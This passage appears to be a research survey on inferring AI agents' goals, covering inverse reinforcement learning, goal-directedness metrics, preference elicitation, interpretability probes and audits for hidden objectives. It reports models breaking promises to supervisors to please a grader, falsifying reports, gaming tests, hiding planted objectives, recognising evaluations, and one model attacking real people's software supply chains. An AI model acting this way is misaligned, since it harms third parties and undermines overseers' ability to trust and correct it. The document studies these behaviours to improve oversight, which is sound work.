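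The next models still scored very low on the benchmark's semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reviewed 160 recordings of the two models' games along with their reasoning. In one common failure, a model correctly noticed an action's local effect but misunderstood how the whole game worked.

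AI systems then improved quickly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, dated July 29, 2026, which scored 100% on the public demonstration games at a cost of $2,986. Tycho combines a model that can take in images with a working simulation of the game, which it tests for errors and uses for planning. The public games differ from the semi-private ones, so the scores of under 1% and 100% are not directly comparable. Still, Tycho shows that an AI system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without being told them.

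ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands how a level works, it generally completes the level with about as many actions as people use. ARC Prize had thought that an AI that solved a game might need far more exploratory actions than a person, so efficiency mattered less than it expected. Most of the remaining difference between models is therefore likely to come from which games they understand.

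ARC-AGI-3 removes the advantage of understanding written instructions, but it keeps several human assumptions. Chollet's games rely on the same core knowledge as the earlier puzzles, and he used human players to set their difficulty. The radio agent would need every screen translated, and a poor translation could make an easy game impossible. The scoring also depends on the agent trying to win once it has discovered how. An agent that preferred to keep exploring, or to make the screen flash, might understand a game perfectly and never finish the first level. A person watching the recordings could notice this if they looked for a goal other than winning.

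## Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with an agent's behaviour and calculates a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Someone who watches an agent lose a game and wonders what else it might be trying to achieve is doing the same thing informally. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000.

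### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In the simplest version, the observer knows every state the world can be in, what each action does, and which action $\pi(s)$ the agent takes in each state. The observer also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. A reward $R$ then explains the behaviour if no other action would have been better:

$$Q_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

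where $Q_R(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent would collect by taking action $a$ once and then carrying on as usual.

A reward that is the same everywhere, such as zero, passes this test whatever the agent does, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward that made the agent's actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the behaviour doesn't show that the answer is right.

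Rewards that aren't constant can be just as hard to tell apart. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that if each state $s$ is assigned any number $\Phi(s)$, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ doesn't change which policy is best. Adding this term is called *potential-based shaping*.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can go from a hall to a loading dock through either a kitchen or a stairwell. Its trip ends at the dock, where it earns 10 points, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Let $\Phi$ be 5 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. The robot now earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points for entering the kitchen and loses 5 for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so from the hall it counts as 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, which cancels the gain. An observer who settled on the shaped reward would predict the robot's route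 correctly but might also conclude that it likes entering kitchens and dislikes leaving them.

Real agents do make mistakes, so later methods usually assume that an agent picks better actions more often instead of always:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means a more careful agent. A robot that goes through the kitchen nine times in ten must have $\beta$ times the difference in value between the routes equal to $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. It could be a careless robot ($\beta = 1$) with a strong preference or a careful one ($\beta = 22$) with a slight preference of 0.1.

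This ambiguity does little harm because it leaves the order of the agent's preferences unchanged. Observers can also rule out many rewards by watching the agent in other environments, for instance after moving the dock. But this assumes that the agent acts optimally, or at least that the observer knows how it departs from optimal behaviour.

### Separating wants from mistakes

Without that knowledge, the problem is much harder. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by two unknowns, its reward $R$ and its *planner* $p$. The planner turns a reward into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R) = \pi$.

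For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The robot that goes through the kitchen, for example, might want nothing and have a planner that produces the same routine whatever the reward is. It might get a point for doing exactly what it does in each state, with a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Or it might lose a point for doing exactly that, with a planner that always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

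Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these silly ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward together. Any such pair contains enough information to work out the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The silly pairs contain almost no information beyond the behaviour, so they are among the simplest. A sensible account also has to specify which of the agent's actions were mistakes, which makes the program longer.

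An agent that usually loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. More generally, reversing both the goal and the level of competence in a sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour gives another explanation of about the same length, so simplicity doesn't favour either.

The result depends on the programming language, as do the universal intelligence scores in the previous section. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account was one character long, but they would already have to know which account was sensible.

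Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the agent does in its environment, so more recordings wouldn't help. Although the observer can already predict everything the agent does there, the reward matters when something about the agent changes. If the chess player gets better at planning, it will win more games if its goal is to win, but lose more if its goal is to lose.

Uncertainty about an agent's goals also makes it risky to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose a helper must press one of two buttons, each of which could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the agent. The worst mistake is to press a button worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which leaves the agent 2 worse off than the right choice would have. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss in that case to 1, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, in general,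 any strategy the helper chooses will be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function.

People constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about how people go wrong. For example, when somebody walks into a glass door, everyone assumes that they didn't see it. Such assumptions are less reliable for agents with unfamiliar senses. If a robot that navigates by ultrasound hit the same door, it probably knew the door was there, since glass reflects ultrasound well, and may have been testing whether it would open.

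Unlike researchers who study humans, engineers can train copies of an agent's design on rewards they have chosen and see how the copies' behaviour differs from the best possible behaviour for those rewards. This would reveal something about the original agent's planner if the copies and the original go wrong in the same way. Engineers can check this assumption by training more copies.

### A cause that the observer cannot sense

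Even an agent that makes few mistakes can mislead an observer who lacks its senses. Suppose a robot carrying medicines through a hospital basement avoids a certain door nine times in ten and takes a longer route. It may dislike the room behind the door. Or it may share its owners' goal of delivering the medicines undamaged, and its infrared sensor may be picking up a heat leak beside the door that no person has noticed.

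Both explanations give a probability of 0.9 that the robot will avoid the door. Each trip is therefore equally likely under either one, and the odds between them are the same after a thousand trips as after none. An inverse reinforcement learning program might not even include the leak among its possible explanations. If its list of states has a single entry for "at the door", it can only attribute the robot's detours to a reward attached to the door or the room, and more recordings would increase its confidence in that explanation.

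Now suppose an engineer seals the leak, and the robot then goes through the door three times in a row. If it dislikes the room, each entry had a probability of 0.1, so all three had a probability of 0.001. If it was avoiding the heat and now enters nine times in ten, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The three entries are therefore 729 times as probable if the robot was avoiding the heat as if it dislikes the room. An observer who had thought dislike a hundred times as likely as heat avoidance should now think heat avoidance about seven times as likely as dislike.

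The engineer could instead have varied the robot's options, by making the detour longer or the delivery more urgent. But a robot that disliked the room and a robot that feared for the medicines might both stop avoiding the room at the same point. A tester therefore has to vary what an agent can sense, as well as its options, to find out what it wants.

Inferring why a robot takes a particular route is harder when nobody suspects that it is responding to a heat leak. The tester could cover the robot's sensors one at a time and see whether its route changes. But if the leak also hisses, the robot can still hear it with the infrared sensor covered and still detect the heat with the microphone covered, so neither test would change the route. A tester who has covered only single sensors therefore shouldn't conclude that the senses are irrelevant. A robot with ten sensors has 45 pairs to cover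 and 1,023 combinations in all.

Covering a sensor and sealing the leak also test different things. If its heat sensor is covered, a robot that wants to protect its medicines, and remembers the leak, will keep avoiding the door, while one that only wants low readings will go in. Doing both experiments can therefore distinguish a goal about the world from a goal about the agent's own instruments.

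### Measures of goal-directedness

A tester who already has a goal in mind can measure how well an agent's behaviour fits it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys such measures, including a common one for navigation. A trip scores zero if the agent never reaches its destination. Otherwise, its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the agent took. The final score is the average over all trips. A robot that walks 10 metres to a medicine cabinet when 8 would have been enough scores 0.8 for the trip. But because the tester chose the destination, the score doesn't show what the robot was trying to reach. A robot that only wanted to charge would get the same score if a charging point stood beside the cabinet.

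Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a more general measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It asks how much better one can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In a simplified form,

$$G(U) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \pi_{U,\beta}(a \mid s) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{|A|}\big],$$

where $U$ is the supposed goal, $\pi_{U,\beta}$ is the behaviour of an agent that pursues it with carefulness $\beta$, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. An agent whose actions can't affect $U$ scores zero, however much $U$ happens to rise.

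The hospital robot either uses the door or avoids it, so random guessing gives each action a probability of 0.5. Predictions based on the goal of staying out of the room can give avoiding the door a probability of 0.9 and using it a probability of 0.1. This goal scores 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. The goal of keeping the medicines away from heat leads to the same predictions while the leak is open, so it gets the same score.

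If the leak is open on half the trips, and the robot uses the door nine times in ten when the leak is sealed, the two goals get different scores. The goal of avoiding heat still predicts nine trips in ten correctly and scores 0.53. The goal of staying out of the room gives the same prediction for every trip. Because the robot now uses the door half the time, that prediction is no better than guessing, and the goal scores zero.

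A goal with a high score therefore fits the behaviour in the situations tested, but other goals may fit equally well. Searching a large collection of goals for the highest score would worsen this problem, because the collection might include Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing exactly what the agent does.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as how much of its ability an agent devotes to a goal it has been given. They first test a model on the parts of a task, then compare its result on the whole task with the result those abilities should allow. If random actions would earn 2 points and full use of the model's abilities would earn 10, a score of 8 is three quarters of the possible improvement. Most of the models they tested did not fully use their abilities, and encouragement made only a moderate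 difference.

This helps distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of effort, but it still starts from the tester's goal. The missing quarter might mean the model was pursuing something else, or that it can do each part of the task but can't keep track of all the parts at once.

### Asking language models what they prefer

Language models can also answer questions about what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues described 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and made them choose one. They repeated the questions with the order reversed, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

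They then fitted a score to each outcome. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, and the probability that the model prefers it to $y$ is

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\big((m_x - m_y)\,/\sqrt{v_x + v_y}\,\big),$$

where $\Phi$ here is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. When one set of scores predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

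Larger models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. If coin tosses decided each preference, a quarter of all groups of three outcomes would form a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of groups in the largest models. More capable models also had preferences more similar to one another's, which they attribute to training on overlapping data. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with their highest score more than 60% of the time.

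Some of the models' preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$, to the utility of $N$ units of each good, and used the curves to calculate how much of one good a model would exchange for another. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. An agent that protects its goals from change might answer like this, but Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show models actively resisting such changes.

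The exchange rates are calculated from fitted curves, not from trades the models accepted. If two curves both have a slope of 1, a vertical gap of only 2.3 between them gives a rate of ten to one. Small but consistent preferences in forced choices can therefore look like enormous differences in value.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that language models' answers to questions about values shift with the format of the question. When they revisited the comparison of lives in a case study and let the model give a neutral answer, neutral answers largely replaced the apparent ranking of nationalities. This seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4o values some nationalities' lives ten times as much as others. The finding that answers in one fixed format become more coherent with scale still stands, but it tells us less about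 goals than it seems to.

Coherent answers can come from something other than a goal. A model could rank outcomes consistently by predicting which ones a typical helpful assistant would choose, without ever acting on that ranking. A post in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter argues that tests of whether models care about animals use scenarios too simple to predict what a model will do in real use, and that models trained with reward may give the answers they predict will score well. It also suggests that "values" may be a misleading metaphor. Preferences would be much better evidence of a goal if they held across different wordings and also predicted what the model does in its work.

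### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that gives the answers it thinks will score well is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, because training usually rewards what the developers want. As with the heat leak, two explanations predict the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, separated the two explanations by changing what the model believed.

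The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that stated as fact what its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, rewarded. If they had told the model directly, it might not have believed them, or might have recognised a test. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the model couldn't just copy the behaviour.

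Changing only this belief left another explanation open. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts to use it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues had seen models reason in this way. They therefore made each set of documents give the grader and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. They trained a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped and compared the copies:

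$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses feature $f$ when it believes the grader $G$ wants it and the other party $D$ wants the opposite. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

Most of the experiments used harmless features, such as whether code had single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour generally grew over the run. Gaps between pairs of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

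A later test had more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then faced a programming task that it could complete only with that tool. One copy believed that the grader wanted the task completed and the leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task completed | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
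|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any of the documents, the late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time, so its honesty in the other condition was mostly a response to what it had learned about the grader. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure, but reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke the promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

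The strongest evidence for the method comes from Højmark and colleagues' tests on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points to 86 for the first model and from 2 to 15 for the second. Redwood had independently judged that the first had the stronger tendency to cheat.

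The main evidence still comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to convince it. The method also doesn't show why a model sides with the grader. It might want a high score for its own sake, or want to avoid changes to some other goal. The experiment compares only the parties that the documents describe, so a model could care more about something they leave out.

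An agent with unfamiliar senses would need a different version of the experiment. Documents can change a language model's beliefs because it learns from text, which has also given it some idea of what a grader is. An agent that senses only radio signals would have to learn the false fact through its receiver. The testers would also need to know what in its world it might be trying to please or exploit, which may have no human equivalent.

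### Agents that suspect a test

All of these methods assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied recognised what the experiment was for when a prompt showed the grader's and users' preferences side by side. GPT-5.5 chose the users' preferred style because it took the contrast for a test. Another model's choice looked like loyalty to users, but its stated reason was that graders would reward siding with them.

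This suspicion is now common. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

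A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and a model that believes it may still behave as usual. But a tester who can't rule out a change in behaviour has much less evidence than if every run counted. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 100 runs but suspects a test in 96 of them. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 3% of the time. If only the other four runs count, the upper limit at the same confidence level is about 53%.

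Testers can narrow this range by measuring how much suspicion changes behaviour. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has published little about this for Mythos 5.2. A review found signs in 43% of the company's audit transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Neither figure shows whether the choices became better or worse, so readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect.

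An unfamiliar sense could make this problem harder to notice. A radio-sensing agent might recognise a laboratory by the signals from its equipment, and the hospital robot might detect fresh sealant beside the door. A scene could look ordinary to the testers and still reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, though a model may excuse it by reasoning that the situation isn't real. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the task. When *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack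 would harm real people. The paper therefore advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

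## Looking for goals inside an agent whose concepts differ from ours

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere, so researchers also look for its goals in its internal states. Any goal they find there is expressed in the agent's own concepts. The hospital robot, for example, might distinguish warm places from cool ones but not rooms from corridors, so someone would have to translate its goal before judging it. An agent faces a similar problem when it learns a better model of the world, because its old goal may refer to things the new model does not contain.

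### Carrying a goal from one world model to another

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer work out how well it is doing. A designer could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes, but then the agent could cover its own fuel gauge.

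de Blanc instead translates the goal. Let $U(i)$ be the value of state $i$ in the old model, and let $\phi(i \mid j)$ be the probability that state $j$ in the new model corresponds to state $i$ in the old one. The value of $j$ is then

$$U'(j) = \sum_i \phi(i \mid j)\, U(i).$$

To find $\phi$, the method uses a second map, from the old model to the new one, and adjusts both maps until the models' predictions match. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same sensor readings.

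In the test case, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. This table shows the best map from ten runs, with rounded values. The third column uses de Blanc's goal, and the last column applies the same map to another goal.

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
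|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of reaching the right end stays the same after the change. The other goal now sends the agent to the fourth cell, which is correct if the designer wanted it next to the right end but wrong if the designer wanted it in the third cell from the left. These were the same cell in the old model, so that model doesn't show which one the designer meant.

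de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that both models have the same sensors and actions. A person trying to translate the goal of an agent that senses only radio signals could not rely on either.

### What a model knows and what a person would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a related difficulty using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera. If a thief took the diamond and left a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI's internal state might represent the diamond as gone, even though the camera still seems to show it. The developers want to train a *reporter*, a component that uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

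Researchers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. One reports what the AI's internal state represents, and the other predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when a correct answer matters most.

The developers could stage some thefts and label them correctly, which would penalise a reporter that copied the viewers' mistakes. But a reporter could still learn to say what a person who knew about those particular tricks would conclude. Unfamiliar senses make the problem worse. If people label the hospital robot's surroundings from ordinary video, they will label every heat leak "nothing there", and the reporter will learn to leave out what the robot's infrared sensor has found.

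Reading a model's written reasoning does not solve the problem either. *Xeno-Interpretability* recounts that Anthropic investigated cases in which Claude models, including Mythos 5, wrote that real systems were simulated. Anthropic warned against inferring a model's beliefs from such statements alone. It found weak evidence that some of the models' statements were more confident than their internal states, or inconsistent with them.

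### From a candidate goal to an intervention

A *probe* is a small network or formula that researchers train to predict some fact from an agent's internal state. To test whether the hospital robot avoids the door because of heat, a tester could record its internal states with the leak open and with it sealed, then train a probe to distinguish the two conditions. The tester would then try the probe at other doors, since it may have learned something specific to the first.

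The tester then seals the leak and changes the robot's internal state in the direction that the probe associates with heat. If the robot is protecting the medicines from heat, it should start taking the detour again. If it dislikes the room behind the door, the change should make little difference. The tester should write down these predictions beforehand and also try random changes of the same size. If those cause detours too, the heat change may be causing them just by disrupting the robot.

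The intervention is necessary because an agent can carry information it does not use. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which internal features correlated well with recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on the network's computation.

Success would still not prove that protecting the medicines is the robot's final goal. The robot might protect them only because it expects a reward, and another experiment would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

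### Beliefs and plans in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 cells across and ranged from open floors to mazes.

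The model made an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. It fetched a key whenever it needed one to open a door. But when there was no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its training gave it something like a small goal that its instructions did not mention.

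They then trained probes to predict what was in each cell from the model's internal state. A small nonlinear network was right about 70% of the time, and its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two steps off on average. A linear probe did much worse. The nonlinear network's predictions gave a rough map of the grid as the model seemed to represent it.

This map might explain some of the model's mistakes. Among moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% would have been right on the decoded map. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well an unrelated map would do by chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal in an open grid. Overall, the decoded map matched slightly fewer of the model's moves than the real grid did (82.5% compared with about 87%).

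Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. The best version got the first five right 7.3% of the time, using internal states recorded before the model reasoned about its move. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, though that is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. With states recorded after the reasoning, the probe was better at predicting the next move (66% compared with 42%) but worse at predicting longer sequences.

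The interventions were less successful. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal state with states from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the states in every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the positions the probes had used had no effect. The study shows that information about the goal's location is present, but not that the model uses it in the form the probes found. The presence of this information also doesn't show that the model is trying to reach the square, because a model instructed to avoid the square would also need to represent its location.

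### Searching for an objective that someone planted

In that study, the researchers knew the goal because they had put it in the prompt. Auditors have to find a goal without being told what it is, and researchers can test them by planting one in a model. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, tested auditors on a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

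In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the exercise many times. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle bias towards Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

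With ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful tool raised this to 58% by having another model write many document openings for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined or changed internal states raised the average from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession.

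Part of the difficulty was interpreting what the tools found. One model wrote programs that gave the expected answers to known tests without solving the problem. A tool found internal features related to the format of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about coding. Success also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Document continuation did best on models that had learned it from documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

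In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to describe their own hidden behaviours. They gave many copies of a model different known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that made each copy describe its own. With this add-on, the investigator succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for document continuation, so the improvement may be small.

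A replica of the model from the 2025 audit shows how finding behaviours differs from finding a goal. The replica had 52 known behaviours that exploited flaws in its scoring. Its answers disclosed 16 of them with the add-on and 2 without it, but never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores. Someone reading those answers would still have to work out what the behaviours had in common.

Other researchers have located planted objectives and switched them off. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) used three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and arguing for Ptolemy's theory of the planets. Suppressing the internal features associated with these objectives reduced the share of relevant answers that showed them from 100% to zero. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but the drop alone does not show whether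 the rest of each answer still made sense.

A newer kind of tool translates internal states into sentences. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how auditors used this tool during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. They found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading.

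Such translators can have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes experiments with models that used a secret word internally without revealing it. The researchers trained other models to answer questions about those internal states, but these models could become bad at detecting the secret word in particular. An auditor should therefore test a translator on concepts known to be present before trusting it when it finds nothing.

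### Distinctions without a human description

Auditors could recognise all these planted objectives because people had chosen them and described them in English. *Xeno-Interpretability* uses the term *xeno-representations* for internal distinctions that a model uses but no human concept adequately captures. To qualify, a structure must appear reliably in a defined set of situations, and changing it must affect the model's computation or behaviour. Attempts to interpret it must also give weak or inconsistent answers even though its effects are stable.

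The paper's examples of xeno-representations are all imaginary. One is an internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected cadence in music, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Something overturns an expectation" roughly describes all three, but the model might be using a more exact relation that people have no word for.

The paper supports the possibility with a counting argument. Any way of dividing a network's possible internal states into two groups is a possible distinction. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many distinctions but only countably many finite descriptions, so most distinctions have no finite description. Real networks have finitely many states, so one could in principle describe any distinction by listing the states on one side of it, but the list might be extremely long.

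A system of only ten on-or-off units has 1,024 possible states, and there are $2^{1024}$ ways to divide those states into two labelled groups. Fewer than $2^{1000}$ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one in 16 million of these divisions can have a description that short.

The same is true of ten light switches. Almost all of these distinctions are arbitrary lists of states, and nothing ever responds to them. The distinctions a network does use are easier to describe than the infinite version of the argument suggests, because the network's weights are a finite description of everything its later layers respond to. The argument therefore shows that many distinctions without short descriptions are possible, but it is not evidence that training produces them. *Xeno-Interpretability* accepts that whether it does is an open empirical question.

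The existing evidence is hard to interpret. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) discusses an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Only a small fraction of the neurons received descriptions that captured much of their behaviour, and one seemed to be about truth, skin or sun. This could be a sign of unfamiliar concepts, though Cappelen and Dever do not treat it as proof. A single neuron often takes part in representing several ordinary concepts, and GPT-4 may have missed a better description. Researchers also usually start with a human concept and look for it in the model, which biases them towards finding familiar concepts.

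A goal that involves an unfamiliar distinction might still be manageable. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a human concept that plays a similar role, or adopting a new word for the agent's concept. They use "gloobish" for whatever an AI detects when its red light flashes. This doesn't explain what gloobish things have in common, but a tester who found that a robot always moved towards them could predict where it would go and keep it out of certain places. With enough examples, people might also learn to recognise gloobish things themselves, so being unable to describe a concept today doesn't show that they could never acquire it.

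### The case for familiar goals

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives reasons to expect today's AI assistants to be much more familiar than an agent whose concepts differ from ours. To predict human writing, a language model must learn to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Further training selects and refines one character, the assistant. If this is right, a psychological description of that character should predict most of what the assistant does, including what it tries to achieve.

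The best evidence comes from how training a model on one behaviour changes its other behaviour. A model trained to write insecure code without being asked may also start saying that it wants to harm people. This broader change does not occur if the training prompts ask for insecure code. The difference makes sense if training changes how the model represents the assistant's character, since secretly sabotaging someone's code suggests malice in a way that following an instruction does not. Researchers have also found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls this sort of misbehaviour and is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters.

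Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be skewed, because features that a model learned from human text may be easier to interpret than those it learned later, so researchers would mostly find the familiar ones. *The Assistant Axis* suggests that the assistant character may not be very stable, because training moves a model towards it but ties it there only loosely.

Something other than a simulated character could also pursue a goal. In one of Marks and colleagues' examples, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be true, so a probe for lying characters could find nothing wrong even though the system as a whole would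 be withholding information it has.

The argument for expecting familiar goals depends on the agent having learned from human text. A radio agent that started from random weights and learned only from reward would have no human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues say that agency learned this way cannot come from a persona. They also think their account might become less accurate for assistants trained in very novel settings, such as work with industrial sensors or genomic data.

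### Evidence that would decide between them

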